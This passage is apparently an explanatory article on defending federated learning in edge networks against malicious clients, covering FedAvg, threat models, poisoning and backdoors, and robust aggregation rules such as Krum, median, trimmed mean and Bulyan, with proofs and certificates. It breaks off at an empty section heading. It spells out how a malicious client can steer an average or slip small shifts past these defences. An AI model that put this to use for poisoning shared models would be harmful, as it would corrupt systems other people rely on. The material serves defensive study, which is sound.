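# Defending federated learning against malicious participants in edge networks

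## How federated learning works at the network edge and how a participant can corrupt it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the devices or organisations that hold them. Each participant, or client, downloads the current model, trains it on its own data and sends back an update, which contains the numerical changes that training made to the model. A server combines the updates into the next version of the model, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training data, but much of it is too private or too bulky to upload.

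Because the data stays on the clients, the server cannot check what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all, so it cannot tell an honest update from a harmful one by inspecting the training. Anyone who controls a client can send whatever numbers they like. Computer scientists call a malicious client Byzantine, a term for any component that may behave arbitrarily. How much harm such clients can do, and which defences work against them, depend a good deal on the details of training.

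### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round into five steps. First, the server selects some of the eligible clients; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The server then sends them the current model weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data. The server collects the updates, often without waiting for the slowest devices, and combines them with an aggregation rule, usually a weighted average. Finally, it applies the result to the shared model.

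McMahan and colleagues described two versions, which differ in what the client computes. Write $w_t$ for the weights at round $t$, $F_k(w)$ for the average error of a model $w$ on client $k$'s data, and $p_k$ for client $k$'s share of all the training examples in the round. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent) each client computes one gradient, $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, which is the direction in which its error rises fastest. The server steps the other way:

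$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k p_k\, g_k$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. This takes a great many rounds, and every round costs an upload from every client that takes part.

FedAvg (federated averaging) has the client do more work between uploads. Starting from $w_t$, the client takes many small gradient steps on batches of its own data, arrives at its own weights $w_{t+1}^k$, and sends the difference:

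$$\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k p_k\, \Delta_k$$

A client that makes $E$ passes over $m_k$ examples in batches of $B$ takes $E m_k / B$ steps. With one pass and a single batch, $\Delta_k$ is $-\eta g_k$ and FedAvg becomes FedSGD. McMahan and colleagues reported that FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than FedSGD. But a client that takes many steps alone drifts towards a model that fits its own data, so honest updates spread further apart.

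In either version, the server receives a list of numbers, one per weight. Even a small digit-recognition network in those first experiments had 1.66 million weights.

### Phones, sensors, vehicles and the servers near them

The edge of a network is the part close to where data are produced, and its clients include phones, wearables, factory sensors, cars and drones. An edge server, such as one at a base station or roadside unit, often sits between these devices and the central server. In this arrangement, called hierarchical aggregation, the edge server combines the updates of nearby devices and passes on one result. *Towards Resilient Federated Learning in CyberEdge Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that group devices by location, computing power or similarity of data.

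If both layers use weighted averages, the final model is the same as if every device had reported directly to the centre, and the long-distance link carries far less traffic. But an attacker who takes over an edge server controls the combined update of every device behind it. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts gateways and roadside nodes among the attractive targets.

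Many edge devices run on batteries, lose their connection, have little memory and seldom receive security patches. An attacker can sometimes reach a device in person and steal it or replace its software. McMahan and colleagues expected clients to upload at 1 MB per second or less and to take part in only a few rounds per day. A defence that makes each client send more data or compute more has to work within those limits.

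Much also depends on the number of clients. In cross-device training, the clients are phones or similar devices. Avent and colleagues give order-of-magnitude figures of a million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 in a round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. They expect 5% or more of the devices in a round to drop out and a typical device to take part only once, so the server has no history by which to judge it. Cross-silo training joins 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, which are nearly always online and generally take part in every round under their own names.

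A single malicious client typically supplies a much larger share of the updates in a cross-silo system than in a cross-device one. One malicious hospital among ten supplies a tenth of the updates in every round. If a server picks 1,000 phones at random from a million for each of 1,000 rounds, one malicious phone would take part once on average. Many edge networks fall between these two settings. For example, a network of fifty roadside cameras has as few clients as a cross-silo system, but the cameras are as exposed as phones.

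### Clients whose data differ

Clients usually hold different kinds of data. One camera may record mostly lorries and another mostly bicycles, and phone owners may type in different languages. Such data is called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), and the degree to which clients differ is called heterogeneity. Clients can differ in how common each label is, what the inputs look like, what a given input means, or how much data they have.

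Most researchers lack a fleet of real devices, so they simulate differences between clients by dividing up a public dataset. The common method draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) uses the form $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall class mix, $q$ is one client's mix and $\alpha$ is the concentration parameter. The clients' mixes become identical as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, and each client holds a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

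Values of $\alpha$ are comparable between papers only if the papers use the same formula. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}_K)$, which gives each of the $K$ classes a weight of $\alpha$, whereas the 2019 formula with ten equally common classes gives each a weight of $\alpha/10$. The 2026 paper uses $\alpha = 0.5$ to represent severe heterogeneity, which is equivalent to $\alpha = 5$ in the 2019 formula. With ten equally common classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, each class's share of a client's data has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points under the 2026 formula and about 24 points under the 2019 formula.

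The Dirichlet method also varies only the mix of labels. It leaves out differences between sensors, such as a cheap microphone and a good one, or lidar and a camera, which are common among real edge devices.

Heterogeneity in clients' data can also hide attackers. Many defences look for updates that differ from the rest, but Dang and colleagues point out that when clients hold very different data, honest updates may already look like outliers. Discarding these updates prevents the model from learning from clients with unusual data, while keeping them makes it easier for a malicious client to pass as one of those clients.

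### Why the average gives way

Take a single weight of the model and suppose that five honest clients send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Their average is 1.04. Two malicious clients now join and each sends −10. The average of all seven is about −2.1, so the server moves the weight in the wrong direction, and twice as far as it should have moved it in the right one. (The median of the same seven numbers is 1.0, which is the intuition behind robust aggregation rules.)

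One attacker is enough, and can do more than push. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can make an average come out at any value it chooses. The proof is one line of algebra. Suppose the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ from the updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ with fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$, and client $n$ wants the result to be $U$. It sends

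$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

and the honest contributions cancel. In the example, a lone attacker beside the five honest clients who wanted an average of exactly −1 would send −11.2. The same trick works on all the weights of a model at once, and no choice of fixed weights prevents it, short of giving the malicious client a weight of zero, for which the server would have to know which client it is.

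The proof assumes an attacker who sees every other update before sending its own and can send numbers of any size. An attacker who can't see the other updates can't move the average to a chosen target, but can still push it arbitrarily far off. Capping the size of each update limits the harm one client can do.

### The attacker's aim, knowledge and capability

Assumptions like these make up a threat model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes threats to federated learning by the attacker's aim, knowledge and capability. The US standards institute NIST uses much the same categories for machine learning in general in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

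In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor attack leaves the model working normally except on inputs with a trigger or property the attacker chooses. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The trained model then classifies green cars with the mark as birds. With a "semantic" backdoor, the model misclassifies all green cars, even without the mark.

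Accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, is the natural measure of an untargeted attack. A backdoor barely changes accuracy, because ordinary test data contain few or no triggers. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model classifies as the attacker wants. Evaluating a defence requires both figures, because a server that discarded every update would keep the backdoor out but also prevent the model from learning anything.

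Attackers in federated learning start with more knowledge than most, because the server sends the model to every client it selects. An attacker whose client took part some rounds ago has at least an old copy. It is less clear whether the attacker also knows the aggregation rule and the honest clients' updates. Blanchard and colleagues assume that it knows everything, and the experiments in *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) use the same assumption by default. A defence is more convincing if it survives an all-knowing attacker, but an attack that needs such knowledge is less of a worry. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces.

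Attackers' capabilities differ mainly in whether they can corrupt a client's data or its updates. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the client's training data, say by swapping labels, and the client's software then computes the update as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself. A model poisoner could directly send any update that bad data can produce, so data poisoning is a special case and seems weaker. Avent and colleagues conjectured that it is provably weaker but knew of no formal result.

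Later work suggests the gap is smaller, at least in the worst case. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024) started with a harmful gradient and worked backwards to data points that would produce it. By poisoning as little as 1% of the training points, they reduced neural networks' accuracy to that of random guessing. An attacker who only mislabels photographs is unlikely to do that much damage. Still, the result is a reason not to treat data poisoning as harmless, especially since, as Avent and colleagues note, far more clients may be vulnerable to having their data tampered with than their updates.

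An attacker's capability also depends on how many clients it controls. Khan and colleagues assume that 20% of clients are malicious, a common benchmark in earlier studies. Shejwalkar and colleagues object to figures this large because an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25% of a keyboard app's billion installations. They consider only two kinds of attacker realistic in production: one who corrupts data before training without seeing the model, and one who has the model and alters updates during training.

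Where enrolment is open, a single attacker can register many fake clients, known as Sybils, instead of breaking into devices. The server cannot see clients' data, so it cannot use that data to identify the fakes. Malicious clients, fake or real, may also collude. They can split a harmful change into parts small enough that none looks unusual alone, or pass what they learn in one round to clients that take part in a later one.

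Privacy attacks and evasion attacks need other defences. Privacy attacks try to recover people's training data from the updates or the model. Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a trained model, without interfering with its training, so that it makes errors.

### Kinds of evidence

A proof can establish what an aggregation rule guarantees against every possible attacker, provided that its assumptions about the honest clients hold. A simulation can show whether a given attack beats a given defence on a given dataset. Most of the literature consists of simulations, which can easily make a defence look better than it is. Of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed, around 30% used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which attacks do little damage anyway. Independent re-tests show whether a published result can be reproduced, and experiments on real networks show whether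 a defence works within the limits of radio links and batteries. Only deployed systems can show what operators actually run and what attackers try. These kinds of evidence sometimes conflict. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one malicious client can wreck plain averaging, but Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated attacks at the scale of real products and concluded that plain averaging is highly robust in practice.

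## What is proved about robust aggregation when clients hold similar data

One malicious client can ruin any average with fixed weights. A server can instead take a median, drop extreme values, or look for updates that lie close together. For several of these rules, there are proofs that training still works whatever the malicious clients send, as long as there are few enough of them.

The proofs are simplest when honest clients hold similar data. Each honest update is then the true gradient $g$ plus random noise, because each client has a different sample from the same population. The server receives $n$ points in $d$-dimensional space, with one dimension per model weight. At least $n-f$ of the points come from honest clients and scatter around $g$, while the rest can lie anywhere. The server has to estimate $g$ without knowing which points are honest. In the earlier example with a single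 weight, the honest clients sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.04, and two malicious clients sent −10 each.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues showed how two malicious clients can defeat the obvious alternative, which is to pick the one update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose one malicious client sends −100 and the other sends −15.8, which it has calculated will be the average of all seven updates. The update closest to the average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks −15.8.

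Their own rule, Krum, leaves distant updates out of the score. For each update $V_i$ the server finds the set $N(i)$ of the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it, and computes

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|V_i - V_j\|^2$$

Krum then applies only the update with the lowest score. In the example, with $f = 2$, each update has three neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.02, the update of 1.1 scores 0.03, and each −10 scores about 240, even though the other −10 is one of its neighbours. Krum therefore returns 1.0. It also returns 1.0 when the malicious clients send −100 and −15.8.

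Krum's proof requires $2f + 2 < n$. Under this condition, every update has at least one honest neighbour, even if all the malicious updates are clustered together, so Krum can select a malicious update only if it is close to honest ones.

That doesn't make the winner a good update, and the guarantee is weaker than the example suggests. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the honest noise in each weight, so that an honest update typically lies $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ from $g$. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's output points, on average, within an angle $\varphi$ of the true gradient, where

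$$\sin\varphi = \frac{\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}{\|g\|}, \qquad \eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

The guarantee holds only if the fraction on the left is below 1. With seven clients, two of them malicious, $\eta$ is about 7.3, so the gradient must be more than 7.3 times as long as the typical noise. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the gradient must be about 36 times as long. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so if it started out as large as the gradient, each of the 100 clients would need batches about 1,300 times larger.

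This matters most late in training, when the gradient shrinks as the model improves but the noise does not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore proved only that the model reaches a nearly flat region, where the gradient's norm is at most $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. Malicious clients may be able to keep the model from improving further.

Krum also discards every client's update but one. To use more of them, Blanchard and colleagues proposed running Krum $m$ times, removing the winner each time, and averaging the $m$ winners. They sketched a proof of robustness for $n - m > 2f + 2$. They also mentioned a faster variant, which computes the scores once and averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, but left open whether it was robust. Researchers now usually call this faster variant Multi-Krum and tend to prefer it to Krum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*,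 gave what they believe is the first proof of its robustness, almost nine years after the original paper. In the example, Multi-Krum with $m = n - f = 5$ averages the five honest updates and returns the exact answer, 1.04.

### Median and trimmed mean

For each weight, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the $n$ values that clients sent. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest of these values and averages the rest. On the seven updates, the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops both copies of −10 but also the honest values 1.1 and 1.2, and returns 0.97.

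Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, asked how close to the best possible model these two rules can get with a limited amount of data. Suppose each of the $n$ clients holds $s$ data points drawn from one population. (Yin and colleagues write $m$ for the number of clients and $n$ for the data points on each.) If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl with a single lowest point, the distance between the learned weights and the best weights is of order

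$$\text{trimmed mean: } \frac{f/n}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}} \qquad\qquad \text{median: } \frac{f/n}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}} + \frac{1}{s}$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of weights.

- $\frac{f/n}{\sqrt{s}}$ is the harm done by the malicious clients. An honest client's gradient is off by about $1/\sqrt{s}$ through chance alone, so a malicious client can be off by as much without standing out, and the share $f/n$ of such clients sets how far they shift the result.
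- $\frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}$ is ordinary sampling error. It would be there with no attacker at all, because the clients together hold only $ns$ data points.
- $\frac{1}{s}$ is a cost of using the median. When the honest noise is lopsided, its median differs from its mean, and the difference shrinks as each client averages over more data.

With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and 10,000 data points per client, the three terms are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0001, so the attack adds about as much error as the shortage of data. With 25 data points per client, they are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04, and the third term, the median's own bias, is the largest. The trimmed mean is therefore better for sensors that hold little data, at least on this measure. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the first two terms, so the trimmed mean has the best possible rate.

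The trimmed mean has stricter requirements than the median. The server must set the amount to trim at or above the true share of malicious clients, and the proof requires the gradients to be sub-exponential, meaning that extreme values are rare. The median can be computed without knowing how many clients are malicious, and its proof requires only that the gradients' variance and skewness be bounded.

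These results are hard to apply to neural networks, whose losses are not bowl-shaped. For such losses, Yin and colleagues proved that at some round the gradient becomes small, with the same error terms, but a small gradient does not imply a good model. The number of weights is a bigger obstacle. The median theorem requires

$$\frac{f}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{d \log(\cdot)}{n - f}} + \frac{0.47\,S}{\sqrt{s}} < \frac{1}{2}$$

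where $S$ measures skewness and the logarithm grows slowly with the amount of data. For the digit-recognition network with 1.66 million weights mentioned above, the middle term alone would call for more than six million clients. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound contains a factor of $d$.

Yin and colleagues also analysed a version for slow links. Each client finishes training on its own data and uploads its model once, and the server takes the median of the models. They proved the same error rate as for the many-round median, but only for quadratic losses, such as in linear regression.

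### The geometric median

The average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the updates. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance, without the square:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_{k} p_k \,\|z - V_k\|$$

where $p_k$ is client $k$'s weight. Squaring makes far-away updates count for a great deal. Without it, each client pulls on $z$ with the same force however far away it is, so a minority can't drag the result to an arbitrary place. With a single weight and equal clients the geometric median is just the median, so the seven updates give 1.0.

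In many dimensions, no formula gives $z^*$ directly. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) computes it with a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm. The server starts from a guess $z$ and gives each update $V_k$ the weight $p_k / \max(\varepsilon, \|z - V_k\|)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. It then replaces $z$ with the weighted average of the updates and repeats.

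The number of repeats affects the result. *FedSECA* (2024) used three when it tested this rule. On the seven updates, starting from the plain average of −2.11, the first three repeats give −0.48, 0.37 and 0.75, and the last is still some way from the exact answer of 1.0. The proofs apply to the exact geometric median or a close approximation to it.

### Why the number of weights matters

Suppose honest updates vary by 0.01 in each of a million weights. The typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient is then

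$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 10$$

A malicious client can submit the average of the honest updates with 10 added to a single weight. This update is exactly as far from the true gradient as an honest one, so Krum, which uses only distances, has no basis for rejecting it. But its error in that weight is a thousand times the variation among honest updates.

The median and trimmed mean prevent this because they are computed separately for each weight. But in a model with a million weights, a malicious client can shift every weight by 0.01, which looks ordinary in each one, and move its update a distance of 10 in a direction it chooses. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that if honest gradients are known only to have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in any direction, the error of either coordinate-wise rule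 can reach the order of $\sigma\sqrt{d f/n}$. The best estimators achieve $\sigma\sqrt{f/n}$, which is smaller by a factor of 1,000 for a million weights. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) used small shifts of this kind in an attack that got past both Krum and the trimmed mean.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan, which filters updates by distance and then by coordinate. The server runs Krum, moves the update it selects to a shortlist, and repeats until the shortlist holds $n - 2f$ updates. Then, for each weight, it finds the median of the shortlisted values and averages the $n - 4f$ values closest to that median. An update that adds 10 to one weight may reach the shortlist, but the second step drops its value for that weight. According to the paper, the attacker's remaining leeway is on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of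 weights, so it shrinks as models grow.

Bulyan requires $n \geq 4f + 3$, a stricter limit on malicious clients than Krum's. With $f = 2$ it needs eleven clients, so it cannot run on the seven updates, which are enough for only one malicious client. A hospital consortium of ten members could tolerate one malicious member under Bulyan and three under Krum. Bulyan's second step also does not remove shifts that are small in every weight, which is why *A Little Is Enough* predicted that its attack would get past Bulyan.

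### A common measure of robustness

Krum's proof concerns angles and Yin and colleagues' proofs concern statistical error, so they are hard to compare. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a definition that covers most of the rules. A rule $A$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ and any subset $H$ of $n - f$ of them,

$$\big\|A(V_1,\dots,V_n) - \bar V_H\big\|^2 \;\leq\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|V_i - \bar V_H\|^2$$

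where $\bar V_H$ is the average of the subset. In words, the squared error of the rule is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. The inequality has to hold for every subset because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. A smaller $\kappa$ is better, and the plain average has no finite $\kappa$ once $f$ is at least 1.

In the example, the honest updates have a variance of 0.0104. The squared error is 0.15 times the variance for the median (0.0016), about 0.5 times for the trimmed mean, and more than 900 times for the plain average. The plain average's error would grow without limit if the attackers sent larger numbers. These ratios are for one attack, whereas $\kappa$ covers the worst possible attack.

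The following table gives the order of $\kappa$ for each rule and the server's work per round, leaving out constant factors. Most entries come from Allouah and colleagues. The value of $\kappa$ for Multi-Krum with $m = n - f$ follows from Bareilles and colleagues' bound. The entry for Bulyan's work relies on the server computing the distances once and reusing them, and assumes that $d$ is much larger than $n$.

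| Rule | Condition | Work per round | Order of $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | $2f + 2 < n$ in the first proof, later $2f < n$ | $dn^2$ | $1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}$ |
| Multi-Krum | $2f < n$ | $dn^2$ | $1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}$ |
| Median | $2f < n$ | $dn$ | $\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ |
| Trimmed mean | $2f < n$ | $dn \log n$ | $\frac{f}{n-2f}\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ |
| Geometric median, to accuracy $\varepsilon$ | $2f < n$ | $dn + d/\varepsilon^2$ | $\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ |
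| Bulyan | $4f + 3 \leq n$ | $dn^2$ | no value in these sources |

As $f$ falls towards zero, so does the trimmed mean's $\kappa$, because with nothing to trim it is the plain average. For Krum, the median and the geometric median, $\kappa$ stays near 1, since their output differs from the honest average even when every client is honest. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. In large rounds, the rules differ a lot in how much computation they need. With 1,000 clients and 1.66 million weights, $dn$ is 1.7 billion operations and $dn^2$ is 1.7 trillion, which may be acceptable in a data centre but not on a roadside unit.

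Bareilles and colleagues define $\kappa^*$ as the smallest $\kappa$ that works for a given rule, and bound it from both sides. For 100 clients with 20 malicious, their formulas put $\kappa^*$ between 1.6 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum with $m = 80$. Both bounds are lower for Multi-Krum, but the ranges overlap, so they don't prove that it is better in the worst case.

The lower bound for Multi-Krum is proved using an example with seven clients, of which two send −1, three send 0 and two send 0.99. Multi-Krum with $m = 5$ keeps the zeros and the 0.99s, because the 0.99s are slightly closer to the rest than the −1s are, and returns about 0.4. But the server cannot determine which clients are malicious, and if they are the two that sent 0.99, the honest average is −0.4.

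The definition is useful because a single theorem then covers training with any rule that satisfies it. Let $F_H(w)$ be the average error of the honest clients, $F^*$ its lowest possible value, $L$ a limit on how quickly its gradient can change, and $G^2$ a limit on how much the honest clients' gradients differ from one another. Allouah and colleagues proved that if each client computes its gradient on all its data for $T$ rounds, and the server keeps the model at which the combined gradient was smallest, that model $\hat w$ satisfies

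$$\|\nabla F_H(\hat w)\|^2 \;\leq\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,\big(F_H(w_0) - F^*\big)}{T}$$

The last term vanishes with enough rounds, but the term $4\kappa G^2$ remains. Allouah and colleagues note that when data differ, some error of this kind is unavoidable for any algorithm. If clients hold identical data, $G = 0$ and the gradient goes to zero. This is a modest result, because the honest clients would all send the same vector and the server could use the vector that most clients sent. The problem is harder in the usual case, where each client computes its gradient on a small random batch and so adds noise.

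The definition also does not solve the dimension problem. Allouah and colleagues' values of $\kappa$ do not depend on $d$, but $\kappa$ multiplies a variance summed over all the weights. In the case with a million weights, this variance is 100, so a rule with $\kappa = 1$ can be off by 10 in one weight and still satisfy the definition.

(Some papers use an older notion, $(\delta, c)$-robustness, in which $\delta = f/n$ and the squared error is at most $c\delta$ times the average squared distance between pairs of honest updates. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) gives the conversion, $c\,\delta = \frac{\kappa}{2}\big(1 - \frac{1}{n-f}\big)$.)

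### Small biases over many rounds

All the rules so far treat each round as if it were the first, and an attacker can exploit this. Suppose 80 honest clients send values for one weight that follow a normal distribution around the true gradient, with a standard deviation of 1, and 20 malicious clients each send a value one standard deviation below the true gradient. None of the malicious values looks odd, but the median comes out about 0.32 too low. (It would come out no lower if they sent −1,000.)

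That error is minor in one round, but the attackers push in the same direction every round, so their effect doesn't cancel over time as honest noise largely does. Once the true gradient is smaller than 0.32, the server moves the weight in the wrong direction on average, and more rounds don't help. Krum's nearly flat region reflects the same problem, since noise makes the attackers' updates hard to distinguish from honest ones in each round.

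The remedy is to have clients average their own gradients over time, which is called client momentum or worker momentum. In place of its latest gradient $g_t$, each client sends

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t$$

where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. If the noise is independent from round to round and the gradient itself changes slowly, the standard deviation of the honest values falls by a factor of $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$. For $\beta = 0.9$ it falls from 1 to 0.23, and for $\beta = 0.99$ to 0.07. The error that the 20 malicious clients can cause in the median shrinks in proportion, from 0.32 to about 0.07 or 0.02.

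*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) paired momentum with an aggregation rule called centred clipping. The server starts from a centre $c$, usually the combined update of the previous round, and limits how far any client can lie from it:

$$c \;\leftarrow\; c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - c)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - c\|}\right)$$

The server leaves an update unchanged if it is within distance $\tau$ of the centre. It moves a more distant update straight toward the centre until it is $\tau$ away, so no client can move the result by more than $\tau/n$ per pass. On the seven updates, with a centre of 1.0 and $\tau = 0.5$, one pass gives 0.89. This is worse than the median's 1.0, but each pass takes only order $dn$ operations and the server does not compare clients with one another. The paper reports that accuracy was stable as $\tau$ varied from 0.1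 to 1,000 and the number of passes from one to five.

Momentum seems to matter more for the theory than the choice of rule. Allouah and colleagues proved a training theorem for clients that use small batches and momentum, with any $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule at the server. When $G = 0$, the expected squared gradient norm falls to zero at the rate $1/\sqrt{T}$, and $\kappa$ affects only how fast it falls. This removes the floor that gradient noise set in Krum's original proof. The theorem requires the momentum coefficient $\beta$ to be closer to 1 for longer training runs, so clients average their gradients over more steps.

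A client can average its gradients only if it takes part repeatedly. Hospitals and fixed roadside cameras do, but a phone that joins only one round has no earlier gradients to average, so the remedy does not work in cross-device training. The client must also store $m_t$, which is as large as the model.

### Certificates for single predictions

A small gradient says little about how the finished model will treat one particular input. Some researchers have therefore sought guarantees for individual predictions.

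Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, train many models, each on a random subset of the clients, and let the models vote on each input. A malicious client can corrupt only the models whose subset includes it. If 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious and each model uses 10 clients, about 82% of the possible subsets contain no malicious client, so at most about 18% of the models are corrupt. Each corrupt model can move one vote from the leading label to the runner-up. If the leading label is ahead by more than about 37 percentage points, the attackers cannot change the outcome, whatever they send. With 50 clients per model, almost two-thirds of the subsets would contain a malicious client, and no lead would be large enough to guarantee the outcome.

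*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the clients into groups and trains one model per group. If the groups do not overlap, $f$ malicious clients can corrupt at most $f$ models. With 100 groups, 19 malicious clients cannot overturn a 70 to 30 vote among the models.

Both methods give up some accuracy for safety, because each model learns from only a few clients' data. Cao, Jia and Gong reported a certified accuracy of 88% on MNIST with 20 of 1,000 clients malicious, meaning that the ensemble classified 88% of the test digits correctly and by a safe margin. Allouah and colleagues reached 98% on the same digits using ordinary training with 17 clients and no attackers. The ten-point gap is only a rough guide to the accuracy lost, since the two set-ups differ and the ensemble also classifies some digits correctly without being able to certify them. Every prediction also requires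 running all the models, which is a heavy load for a small device.

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a defence against backdoors that needs only one trained model. During training, the server clips the model's weights to keep them within a set size and adds random noise to them. To classify an input, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote. A change to the weights that is small compared with the noise can't alter the vote much, so a radius can be computed for each test input. The prediction is certain to stay the same as long as the attackers' change to the training data is smaller than that radius. The radius depends on the number of attackers, the share of data they poison and the length of training.

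This guarantee is narrower than the ensembles' because it holds only for backdoors of limited size. More noise widens the radius but damages the model. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a backdoor attack called F3BA. CRFL stopped the attack when there was enough noise for the radius to cover the whole trigger, but with "a huge sacrifice on accuracy".

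### What the proofs take for granted

Every proof sets a limit on the number of malicious clients among those taking part in a round, not in the whole population. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server picks 50 clients at random, it will draw 10 malicious clients on average. Bulyan can tolerate 11 out of 50, and by the binomial distribution about 29% of rounds would exceed that. Rules that tolerate almost half are much safer here, but someone who registers thousands of fake clients can exceed any of these limits.

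Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan also need $f$ as an input. A server can set $f$ high to be safe, but *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that overestimating the number of attackers raises the lowest $\kappa$ that a rule can achieve.

The proofs assume an honest server that sees each client's update separately, so they don't cover an edge server controlled by an attacker or a system that hides individual updates for privacy. Most of the proofs also assume that every client responds on time. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, only malicious clients fail to send an update, and the server counts a missing update as zero. An honest phone that loses its connection would therefore count toward $f$.

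The guarantees about training also assume that honest updates are similar, either because the data come from one population or because $G$ is small. The ensemble certificates do not need this assumption because they hold however the models were trained, but models trained on a few dissimilar clients would agree less often and certify fewer predictions. Krum's proof and Allouah and colleagues' theorems also assume that each client sends a gradient or a running average of gradients, computed at the model the server has just sent out, which is not what clients send in FedAvg.

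The training theorems measure success by the honest clients' average error. A backdoor barely changes that average, so a model can have a gradient of zero on it and still contain a backdoor.

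## Proven limits: differing data and an unknown number of attackers

Ten clients each send the server a single number. Eight send 0 and two send 1. If all ten are honest, the correct average is 0.2, but if the two that sent 1 are malicious, it is 0. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, and that answer is off by at least 0.1 in one of them.

A better aggregation rule can't solve the problem of telling an attacker from an honest client with unusual data, because the updates don't contain the information needed. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) expressed this problem as a formal limit in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*.

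The malicious clients need no special skill. They could run the ordinary training software on made-up data, so this limit applies to data poisoning as well as model poisoning. (The two do differ in how well the finished model handles new data. *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that clients free to send any update can do more harm there than clients that only corrupt their data.)

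### A floor under the error

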